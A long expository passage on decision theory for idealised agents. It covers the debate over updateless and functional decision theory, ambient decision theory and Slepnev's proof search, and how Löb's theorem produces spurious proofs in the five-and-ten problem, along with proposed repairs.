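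Demski concedes that the FDT paper should have defined fairness and offers UDT as a clearer example. An updateless agent gets the highest expected utility as judged by its own prior. This claim is precise in games with one player and random events, and such games cannot represent a punishment for following a particular theory.

MacAskill objected to this standard with an example. Suppose someone's prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. The standard seems to require her to choose avocado. Demski answers that it doesn't, because the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This answer resolves the sandwich example, but it doesn't persuade anyone to go by the prior after tails, when the policy conflicts with the updated preference.

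### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill thinks defenders of FDT have answered a different question from the one CDT and EDT address. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but players use rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. He reads CDT and EDT as criteria for acts, and FDT as the claim that an act is right if it follows from the best procedure.

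MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if people should become cooperators because others can recognise their character or will meet them again. In counterfactual mugging, it would be right to become a payer before the predictor makes her forecast, but to refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails. Someone with the right character would therefore pay after tails, which would be the wrong act. MacAskill accepts this kind of result and sees no contradiction in it.

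Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best actions. He points out that agents who use CDT or EDT would often choose FDT if they could pick a procedure for later problems, while agents who use FDT would keep it. MacAskill can accept all of this because of his distinction. Demski's argument should persuade only someone who already thinks that a criterion of rational action should recommend its own use.

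Schwarz recommends getting the useful behaviour by building agents with different desires. A proud person who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit has a causal reason to refuse, and someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own has a causal reason to cooperate. He also says that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours.

A discussion under his review weakens that last claim. Three pilots with the same data control a plane by majority vote, and they should divert only if one of them has malfunctioned. Each pilot's vote makes a difference only when the other two disagree, which is a sign of a malfunction. So a pilot who follows causal decision theory seems to have reason to vote for diverting even when none of them has malfunctioned. Schwarz called the result perplexing and admitted that this Newcomb-like problem would be relatively easy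 to set up.

### Updating and consequences are separate questions

MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's account of what depends on a choice:

- A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on her method. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some cases like this.
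- A brain lesion might cause both a taste for one-boxing and a full box. FDT ignores that correlation. If someone inspects the lesion and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably counts it. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change between these cases could reverse the right choice. Demski replies that in any theory a small change can tip the balance between two options.
- Two calculators might differ only in that one prints a minus sign wherever the other omits it. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to their users, so there may be no fact about which processes share the agent's algorithm. Demski calls this a big challenge.

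An updateless agent need not take on any of these problems. MacDermott and colleagues treat the choice of whether to update as separate from the choice of how to account for consequences, so the evidential, causal and functional accounts each have an updateful and an updateless version. To be updateless, an agent must evaluate its whole decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations, because an agent that chooses a rule but still conditions on what it has seen will almost always behave as if it were choosing a single act.

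| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

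When the boxes are transparent, the agent's choice depends only on whether it updates. The updateless causal agent takes one box because, in this model, its rule causes the prediction. It still defects against its twin, because changing its own rule has no physical effect on the twin's. Someone who accepts MacAskill's points about algorithms could therefore use the updateless evidential theory, which MacDermott and colleagues think is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. That theory still violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The updateful functional theory doesn't, but it still faces the difficulties about algorithms.

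Some counterexamples to FDT depend on both of its parts. In Schwarz's "Procreation", a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a causal agent would. One reader objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on it. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father did. For the argument to work, the man must treat his father's decision as dependent on his own, which an updateless causal agent would refuse to do, and set aside the fact that he already exists, which an updateful functional agent would refuse to do.

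### Older views on plans and binding

Philosophers were debating whether an earlier plan can justify a later act long before UDT. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended "resolute choice": an agent adopts the plan it judges best and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. He contrasted this with "sophisticated" choice, in which an agent foresees that it will abandon certain plans and so never adopts them. McClennen used resolute choice to defend people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. In Yudkowsky's game with the switch, a resolute player who had chosen X before noon would leave the switch alone after the die was rolled, and so save the second penny. UDT keeps expected utility theory and, unlike resolute choice, also applies to agents that never adopted a plan.

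David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser", in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that people can partly see one another's dispositions, so constrained maximisers get more chances to cooperate. He also argued that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. MacAskill rejects this second claim. Schwarz thinks Gauthier's view is similar enough to FDT that the FDT paper should have discussed it.

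In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier added a restriction that separates his view from UDT. When the time comes to act, the agent must still expect to do better by carrying out its plan than if it had never adopted one. Parfit's hitchhiker meets this condition, because paying the driver is better than having stayed in the desert. An agent asked for $100 after tails does not, because without the plan it would have kept its money. On Gauthier's later view, then, it would be rational to pay the driver but not the mugger.

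Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) that needing to bind oneself is not a sign of irrationality. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She enjoys each piece, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. No single piece changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she does better to eat each piece she is offered, and she ends up eating them all and losing Eden. If Eve could bind herself, she would stop at some large number. They conclude that her inability to bind herself is a misfortune and doesn't show that her way of deciding is wrong.

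When applied to counterfactual mugging, this contradicts the claim that a rational agent shouldn't need to bind itself. Eve's problem is also hard for UDT 1.1 because she has no best policy. Eating more pieces is always better as long as the number is finite, but stopping at any point is better than eating them all.

Christopher Meacham answered them in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He showed that the same excuse would have surprising effects on other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. He explored instead a "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial probabilities. This is the closest of the older views to UDT, and like UDT it doesn't require the agent to have actually bound itself. But Meacham was writing about an agent's acts and probabilities in the usual philosophical sense, while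 Dai wanted to explain how other programs can depend on the output of the agent's program.

Meacham also excluded policies that would falsify a prediction. Suppose a predictor puts a million in a transparent box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. An agent that takes one box when the million is missing and both when it is there will always prove her wrong. MacDermott and colleagues don't need to exclude such policies, because their predictor forecasts only the agent's response to a full box.

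### Commitment to one's past self

Some people sympathetic to updatelessness suggest that it describes a norm of keeping faith with one's earlier self, not a theory of rational choice. On their view, CDT or EDT may still be right about which act serves the agent's interests now. An agent following the norm makes a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It can then pay the mugger, or even take the box with the bomb, without claiming to benefit, much as someone might keep a promise that is against their interests.

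This reading removes much of the dispute, because both sides agree that the disposition to pay is worth having before the toss. A designer who chooses what kind of agent to build before any predictor examines it may have little need to settle whether the eventual payment is rational.

The commitment reading and UDT differ in substance for an agent that first considers the question after the coin has landed tails. The agent has made no commitment, and making one now would gain it nothing from this predictor, but UDT still recommends paying. To reach the same result, the commitment reading must assume a duty to keep promises that the agent never made but would have made if asked in time.

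Such a duty also requires an earlier point of view from which to judge the promise, and the agent may never have had one. If the mugger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent may have known the digit before it heard of the game. In that case, no past self knew the rules without also knowing the result, so the agent is supposed to be loyal to a self that never existed.

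## Ambient decision theory

Both sides of the dispute over paying assume that the agent knows what depends on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is told that the predictor's forecast matches the agent's answer. Dai left finding such dependences to a mathematical intuition module, which he did not specify. Ambient decision theory replaces that module with a search for formal proofs. Nesov introduced the theory with a puzzle about what an agent using it could be controlling.

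### Controlling a fixed number

An ordinary control problem specifies which variable the controller can set and how the result depends on it. A thermostat can turn the heating on or off, and the temperature of the room depends on which it does. *Controlling Constant Programs* considers problems that don't specify such a variable. For example, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be written as a short program. The agent is also a program, agent(), which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

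```
world():
    if agent() = 1 then opaque = 1,000,000 else opaque = 0
    if agent() = 1 then return opaque else return opaque + 1,000
```

The first line is the prediction and the second is the choice. Neither program takes any input or involves chance, so the result of world() is as fixed as the product of 123 and 456. The two calls to agent() can't simply be treated as inputs, because a programmer could replace each call with the agent's full code, and world() would then be one long calculation with no label on the agent's choice.

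Demski and Garrabrant pose the same puzzle with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can act on the game's world and see what happens. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, and it is unclear how to define "choosing" for her.

In Nesov's answer, the result of world() is fixed, but the agent usually can't work it out in advance, because it would first have to know its own decision. It can still prove statements that connect the two, such as "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000". The agent normally can't prove "agent() = 1" before it decides, but it can make that statement true by returning 1, which also makes its consequences true, including "world() = 1,000,000".

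So the agent determines which number a fixed definition refers to, rather than changing one number into another. Similarly, the wording of "twice the number I am about to name" stays the same, but the speaker determines what it refers to by naming a number.

We can say that the agent controls the result even though the result was always going to be a million, just as we say that a thermostat controls a room's temperature even in a deterministic world. The direction of control is harder to justify, because the logical implication runs both ways. In the program above, "agent() = 1" implies "world() = 1,000,000", and "world() = 1,000,000" implies "agent() = 1". It is natural to say that the agent controls the world, and not the other way round, because only agent() compares the possible results and chooses its output accordingly.

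### Slepnev's proof search

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described a procedure that exercises this kind of control. The agent has the complete source code of both programs and does the following:

1. It generates every formal proof up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", it records the action a and the value u.
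3. When the search is over, it finds the highest u on record and returns the a that goes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, the proofs the agent needs are short. If agent() = 1, the first line of the program sets opaque to 1,000,000, and the second line returns that amount. If agent() = 2, the first line sets opaque to 0, and the second returns 1,000. Neither proof uses the code of agent(). The agent returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

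The second proof's premise is false because the agent does not return 2. In standard logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "If agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is also true. An agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes.

Slepnev argues that the agent can't find such a proof. Suppose it did, and 5,000,000 was the highest value on record. The agent would then return 2. This would make the premise true, so world() would return 5,000,000. But world() returns 1,000 when the agent returns 2, so the axioms of arithmetic would be inconsistent. The same argument works for other world programs, because the agent always makes the premise of its highest-valued statement true and so receives the value in that statement.

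A reader wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and then prove whatever it liked about taking both boxes. The reader's answer was that the argument assumes the agent's axioms are consistent, which the agent can't prove. (By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency.)

The argument rules out only proofs that make an action look better than it is. It still allows spurious proofs, which make an action look bad and are valid only because the agent then avoids that action.

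The procedure handles only suppositions about the agent itself. If the agent supposes that a different program returns a value that it doesn't actually return, the agent can't make that true, and Slepnev says the method would "fail miserably". The world must also depend only on what the agent returns. A world that inspected the agent's code could pay nothing to any agent that searches for proofs.

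Nobody could run the search in practice, either, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10²⁶⁰ strings of 200 symbols to check. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev called the method completely impractical and suggested that a more realistic agent might check proofs it reads in game theory books. His aim was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider what would happen if it acted differently.

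### A copy with different code

It seems the agent could get the same result more simply by running the program once with each option in place of agent(), as in the oracle proposal for UDT 1.0. When a reader asked what proof search adds, Slepnev replied that it adds little beyond letting the agent notice when another program is equivalent to the agent.

Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem needs that ability. The predictor now runs agent2(), which has different code but always returns the same output as agent(). For example, it might check the same proofs in reverse order.

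```
world2():
    if agent2() = 1 then opaque = 1,000,000 else opaque = 0
    if agent() = 1 then return opaque else return opaque + 1,000
```

Replacing agent() with a number now affects only the second line. Whatever agent2() returns, the program yields $1,000 more with 2 than with 1, so an agent that uses the simpler method takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that searches for proofs can first prove that agent2() = agent(). It can then prove that world2() returns 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if the agent takes both, so it takes one box.

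This works only if the agent finds the proof of equivalence within its length limit. If it can't, and can't work out the output of agent2() in any other way, it has no proof of what either action yields, so the procedure gives it no guidance.

In Nesov's third version, the world takes the agent's action as an explicit input, while the predictor still runs agent2(). The problem is the same, but the labelled input can lead the agent to think that its choice matters only there. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". He proposes inserting agent() as the input, forgetting where it went in, and having the agent work out every dependence from the resulting program.

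The world program also doesn't have to refer to the agent by the agent's own name. If the world program calls agent1() and agent2(), and the agent knows its own code as agent3(), the agent can decide in the same way once it has proved all three equivalent. The theory is called "ambient" because the agent may control the world from anywhere in it, and part of its task is to discover where. *Controlling Constant Programs* describes the agent as initially "nowhere and everywhere".

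The March 2012 post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes a causal agent in the same setting. ("ADT" is Nesov's abbreviation for ambient decision theory.) This agent can run other programs but can't prove that two programs have the same output. Running its copy would never end, so it treats the copy's output as an unknown independent of its own choice. It therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

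One reader asked what happens if the world program calls the same agent() twice, once for each prisoner. The reply was that even the causal agent then cooperates, and that it defects only if the second prisoner has a different name. The causal agent's decision therefore depends on how the programmer writes the problem. An ambient agent doesn't have this fault as long as it can find the proofs it needs.

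### Preference as a definition

In an October 2010 sequel, listed on LessWrong as *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov dropped the requirement that the world be a program. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory, to which Nesov adds two symbols, A for the agent's actual action and O for the actual outcome. The agent's code can define A. Any suitable set of axioms can define O, so the outcome could be a real number, an infinite set or some other mathematical object.

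This matters because an agent may be able to reason about a world that no program can compute exactly. Newton's laws, for example, use real numbers with infinitely many digits. A program can only approximate these numbers, but it can prove from the laws that energy is conserved.

The agent uses outcomes only to rank its actions, so Nesov then replaces O with U, the actual utility. He calls the definition of U the agent's *preference*. The definition matters because U itself is a single number, and the agent can't work out from the number alone how to obtain it. Suppose two agents face the original Newcomb program. The first agent's definition of U is "the result of world()", and the second's is "1,000,000". If the first agent takes one box, both definitions refer to the same number. But the second agent can prove that U = 1,000,000 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer either action.

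The agent must also work with a definition of A without knowing A's value. If it proved A = 1 with time left to search, it could then prove "if A = 2, then U = 5,000,000", because the premise would be false. It would then take both boxes after proving that it wouldn't. Knowing U would be just as harmful. If the agent knew that U = 1,000,000 and also proved "if A = 2, then U = 1,000", then A = 2 would imply a contradiction, from which any value of U follows. An outsider can safely prove A = 1 by following the agent's program to the end, but the agent has to act before it can finish doing the same.

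The agent also can't use its rule of choice as an axiom in its reasoning. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed the axiom that if one action implies a higher value than another, the agent doesn't take the second. In Newcomb's problem, it follows that the agent doesn't take both boxes. But a false premise implies anything, so it also follows that taking both boxes would yield $5,000,000, which is more than taking one box would yield. By the same axiom, the agent doesn't take one box either. It has to do one or the other, so the axioms are inconsistent. Slepnev's agent avoids this because its program applies the rule to finished proofs, which don't use the rule as an axiom.

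Decision theories usually start with a table of what each action yields, but an ambient agent has to discover this table. Nesov defines a utility function as a function F such that the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can work out the value of F for every available action. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes a function that returns U for every input, which would satisfy the first condition but not help the agent choose.

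The agent can't find two utility functions that disagree. If F and G gave different values for action x, then "A = x" would imply two different values of U. The agent could then derive a contradiction from "A = x" and prove that x yields arbitrarily high utility, which Slepnev's argument rules out. The designer therefore needs to define utility only for the actual world, and the agent's proofs determine the values of the actions it doesn't take.

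This partly solves Dai's problem of translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. A designer can now state preferences in any formal theory, including one that describes physics directly. But the designer still has to write axioms that identify people, or whatever else matters, in that description.

### How ambient decision theory differs from TDT and UDT

Before an agent can use TDT, someone has to draw a graph of what depends on the agent's computation. *Controlling Constant Programs* traces ambient control to this problem. Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision could control the world through more places than the agent's own location, which raised the question of how to find those places.

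| | TDT | UDT 1.1 | Ambient decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent learns what depends on its choice | From a graph supplied in advance | From the mathematical intuition module | By proof from definitions of the agent and its utility |
| How it considers an option | Sets the output of its computation in the graph | Conditions on a policy | Takes the option as the premise of an implication |
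| What it does with observations | Updates on them | Chooses a response to each in advance | The basic model has none |
| What it does about unproved mathematics | Adds nodes for unknown results | Assigns probabilities | Ignores whatever it can't prove |

Nesov at first thought UDT also needed somebody to supply the dependences. In the comments on AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), he wrote that UDT doesn't search the world for copies of the agent and has to be given their locations. Dai replied that although he had always written S in his world programs, it stood for the agent's actual source code. The agent was supposed to know this code by quining and consider anything logically related to it, though Dai didn't yet know how to make this work. Nesov conceded that UDT was "secretly ambient control, expressed a notch less formally".

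Updateless and ambient decision theory agree about where dependence comes from, but proof search doesn't determine whether the agent should update. In counterfactual mugging, an agent pays if it searches for proofs about the average of the results after heads and after tails. If it instead discards the heads half of the program on seeing tails, it refuses to pay. Both agents search for proofs in the same way, but they define the utility U differently.

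LessWrong's definition of ambient decision theory also separates control over what a fixed definition refers to from the refusal to update, treating them as two aspects of UDT. AlephNeil's post mainly covers the refusal to update and takes as given which parts of the world respond to the agent's strategy.

Nesov's basic model has no observations, but he suggested adding them by having the agent return a program that takes an observation as input, instead of a single action. In effect it would choose a policy, as UDT 1.1 does. If the definition of U also stays the same whatever the agent observes, the agent is updateless.

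Replacing the module with proofs makes a larger practical difference. The discussion under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a module that misleads the agent without assigning high probability to anything false. The world returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The module assigns 99% probability to "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and to "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. A designer therefore can't make a module safe just by rewarding it for assigning high probability to true statements. Slepnev's agent would do better, because it can easily prove from the world's code that returning 1 yields 1,000.

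On the other hand, a module can give the agent an estimate when there is no proof. In almost every real decision, an ambient agent can't prove what an action yields, so it has nothing to record for that action, even if the evidence strongly suggests that the action is good.

The theories may also differ in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem. Under Dai's formula, the answer depends on the agent's probabilities. An ambient agent would avoid gum only if it could prove that chewing implies a worse result, and a correlation between chewing and the gene doesn't prove that. AlephNeil argues that UDT gives the same answer in the smoking lesion, an older version of the problem. The lesion could affect the agent's choice only by determining part of its code, and AlephNeil takes UDT to treat the code as entirely up to the agent. One reader said that this seemed like cheating. The complaint is fair, since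 an agent whose code depends on a gene can't change that by assuming otherwise.

Both Dai's and Nesov's agents also need a correct description of themselves. After Dai mentioned quining, another participant asked how an agent could check that the code it has is its own. The agent would have to answer "yes" if the description was correct and "no" if somebody had altered only the description. The participant concluded that this is impossible unless the agent can read its code from outside.

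People don't have access to their source code, so Dai suggested that a person could instead ask what would follow if everyone with exactly her experiences and memories made the same choice. The objection was that two such people might still act differently if a hidden fault made one of them defect.

### What became of the name and the ideas

The name "ambient decision theory" did not last. LessWrong lists eight posts under it, but only Nesov's sequel has "ambient" in its title. Three later posts by Slepnev, from December 2011 to March 2012, continue the work on proof search but use "UDT" in their titles. *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* also refers to "formal models of UDT". Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* then gave the abbreviation "ADT" a second meaning.

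The ideas behind ambient decision theory outlasted the name. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* had already used proof search to make programs cooperate, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied such cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. The keywords of Soares and Fallenstein's paper on proof search and graphs include UDT but not ambient decision theory.

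Nesov's question about how to discover dependence also remained open in FDT, whose decision function may occur anywhere in the world. Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", since such agents are possible. That may work for a person, who doesn't know exactly what kind of agent she is. It helps Slepnev's agent less, because that agent has its complete source code and would still have to suppose something mathematically false about the code.

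## Misleading proofs about actions not taken

An ambient agent compares its actions by proving statements of the form "if I do this, I get that". Slepnev's argument rules out proofs that make an action look better than it is, but not spurious proofs, which make an action look bad and are valid only because the agent then avoids the action.

### Five dollars or ten

The simplest example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own code and the world's, and the world's code yields two proofs:

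- If A = 5, then U = 5.
- If A = 10, then U = 10.

An agent that relies on these two statements takes the $10. The five-and-ten problem is that if the agent is going to take the $5, then "if A = 10, then U = 0" is also true, and an agent that relies on that statement has a reason to take the $5.

Slepnev's original agent acts on the highest value it finds, so a spurious 0 does no harm if the agent also finds the genuine 10. The spurious value can mislead the agent if the genuine proof is too long to find, or if the agent stops at the first value it can prove for each action. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how the agent, before it has decided, can prove a spurious value for a bill it won't take.

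### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". Write □P for the claim that a proof of P exists, which is itself a statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Arithmetic can therefore prove this implication only for statements it already proves, which is surprising because one would expect it to do so for every P. When P is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and we get Gödel's theorem that if arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

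Löb's theorem follows from three conditions on provability, and *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) confirms that the natural way of defining provability in arithmetic satisfies them:

- If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P.
- ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- ⊢ □P → □□P.

The proof uses a self-referential statement S, "if S is provable, then P", which one can build by a method like quining. Suppose that ⊢ □P → P.

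1. If S is provable, then by the third condition "S is provable" is provable too. Together these two give a proof of P. So ⊢ □S → □P.
2. Combining this with the supposition gives ⊢ □S → P.
3. But □S → P is just S, so ⊢ S.
4. By the first condition, ⊢ □S. Step 2 then gives ⊢ P.

### Proving that the $10 is worth nothing

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, applies the theorem to the two bills. Suppose that the agent tries possible values for each bill in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, and it knows this about itself. The following reasoning then works inside Peano arithmetic:

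1. If A = 5, then U = 5, so the agent records 5 for the $5 bill.
2. Suppose that "A = 5" is provable.
3. Then "A ≠ 10" is provable, because the agent takes only one bill.
4. Then "if A = 10, then U = 0" is provable, because a false premise implies anything.
5. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill, so it records 0.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5. So A = 5.

Steps 2 to 6 show that if "A = 5" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A = 5" is therefore provable. The agent finds a proof that the $10 bill is worth nothing and takes the $5, having proved only true statements.

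Step 5 depends on the agent's knowledge of its search order. Without it, the agent could prove that a proof of the 0 exists, but not that it would find this proof before the proof of the 10. If the argument didn't need this knowledge, one could swap the bills and prove "A = 10" as well, which would make arithmetic inconsistent.

### Valid proofs from a bad search

Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten UDT. cousin_it (2012) gave a working example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u while all others yield at most u, the agent takes that action.

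Q searches for a proof of only one statement, X: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent accepts it, takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent takes no other action. Arithmetic can therefore prove that X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent gets 5, although another action would have yielded 10.

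Anyone who supplies the mathematical intuition module that Dai left unspecified has to guard against this problem, because a module that returns only valid proofs can still lead the agent to a bad action. Nesov observed in the discussion that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it skips the genuine arguments, and that this is enough to make the spurious argument's conclusion true.

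A designer could build such a module by accident. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof about the better action has to follow the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. If the module starts with actions that seem likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent would choose the right action, but still because of the spurious proof.

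One suggested remedy is to filter out the spurious proofs, for instance by rejecting an implication when its shortest proof works by refuting its premise. Slepnev replied that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the order in which the agent lists proofs.

Others suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that every action has some chance of happening. This works for the choice between two bills but not in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's program runs once for the prediction and once for the choice. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes, and the two runs act at random independently. If the agent takes one box by accident, the predictor has still probably left that box empty, so taking one box looks worthless. cousin_it pointed out that the random events in all copies of the agent would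 have to be perfectly correlated. To arrange this, the designer would first have to find all the copies, which the agent was supposed to do itself.

### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

Nesov worked out the first successful repair in the spring of 2011. Under this rule, the agent begins by looking for proofs that it won't take one of its actions. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. The forum called this "playing chicken with the universe".

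Suppose Peano arithmetic proved "if A = 10, then U = 0". The world's code also gives "if A = 10, then U = 10". U can't have both values, so arithmetic would prove "A ≠ 10". The agent would find that proof and, following the rule, take the $10, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, this can't happen. So arithmetic doesn't prove "if A = 10, then U = 0", and the agent never carries out the rule.

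Like Slepnev's earlier argument, this one relies on an assumption about the axioms that the agent can't prove, so the agent is safe from spurious proofs but can't prove that it is.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. An agent that could edit its own code might also remove the rule. The rule never does anything visible, so an agent that can't prove why the rule protects it may have little reason to keep it.

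### The model with a halting oracle

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds the rule into a complete agent. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. With one, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking whether a program that searches for the proof would stop. The agent then does the following:

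1. If the axioms prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a value u such that the axioms prove "if A = a, then U = u".
3. It takes the action with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world's code gives 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. The argument about the $10 bill shows that sound axioms can't prove any other values, so the agent takes one box. The same proof works for the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents.

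The oracle removes the earlier agent's length limit, which was arbitrary because nothing in the decision problem determined it. The oracle also gives a clear meaning to "the best action" in a deterministic world. If the outcome of every action is provable from the axioms, the agent takes the action with the best provable outcome.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do what a halting oracle does, so this is a definition of good choice and not a method anyone could use. It also fails if the axioms don't settle what some action yields. Slepnev's instruction for that case is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He conceded in the comments that such cases often arise in games between players who differ, and that he had no good solution for them. (Readers also corrected him on a point of logic. If the rule in step 1 ever came into play, the axioms would be unsound,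 but not necessarily inconsistent, because they may be unable to prove what the oracle's answers make the agent do.)

Another hidden assumption is that the agent can always tell which of two utilities is larger. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, this holds for whole numbers and fractions, but the algorithm doesn't work when utilities are real numbers.

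### Searching without an oracle or a fixed limit

Without an oracle, an agent with no limit on proof length has to decide when to stop searching. If it stops as soon as it has one value for each action, one of those values may be spurious. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (March 2012) adds a check before the agent acts. Once the agent has a value for every action, it searches all proofs up to a length far greater than L, the length of the longest proof it has used. This new limit could be 10ᴸ, for example. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take one of its actions, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value.

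Suppose the first search found a proof of "if A = 10, then U = 0". Combining it with the genuine proof for the $10 bill gives a proof of "A ≠ 10" that is only slightly longer than the two together. The second search would find this proof, and the agent would take the $10. Since the agent is now an ordinary program that stops, the axioms of arithmetic could also be used to prove that it took the $10, which is a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, the first search cannot find the spurious proof.

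This agent could run on an ordinary computer, but with proofs of 200 symbols the second search would cover proof lengths up to 10²⁰⁰. The protection also works only if the second search can reach the genuine proof, so the agent can still be misled when a good result takes a long enough calculation to establish. If some action has no provable value, the first search never ends.

### An agent that knows its search order

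Benson-Tilsen's main result shows how far an agent can do without the rule by using a sensible search order. His agent has a halting oracle and a finite set of actions. For each action, it tries possible utilities in a known order and records the first one it can prove. The result requires that utility depend only on the action and that the true outcome of each action be provable.

Whatever order the agent tries values in, it records either the true value or the first value it tries for each action. If it could prove a false value for an action, it could also prove that it won't take that action. It could then prove every value for that action, including the first.

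The agent's choice therefore depends only on these two numbers for each action. Suppose it can open one of three envelopes:

| Envelope | True value | First value the agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 7 |
| Green | 8 | 3 |
| Blue | 10 | 4 |

Suppose it is provable that the agent won't open the blue envelope. Then the agent records 4 for blue. It records either 5 or 7 for red, so it doesn't open blue. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent won't open blue. The same argument with 3 in place of 4 rules out green. The agent opens the red envelope, the worst of the three, because it happened to try low values first for the others.

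Benson-Tilsen proves that one action always survives this kind of elimination and that a single pass through the list finds it. He also proves that starting with the highest possible utility for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result in every such world. If the agent could then prove that it wouldn't open the blue envelope, it would record the highest possible value for blue and so have a reason to open that envelope. This order therefore has the same effect as playing chicken, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that agents of this simple kind can't be sure of doing well any other way.

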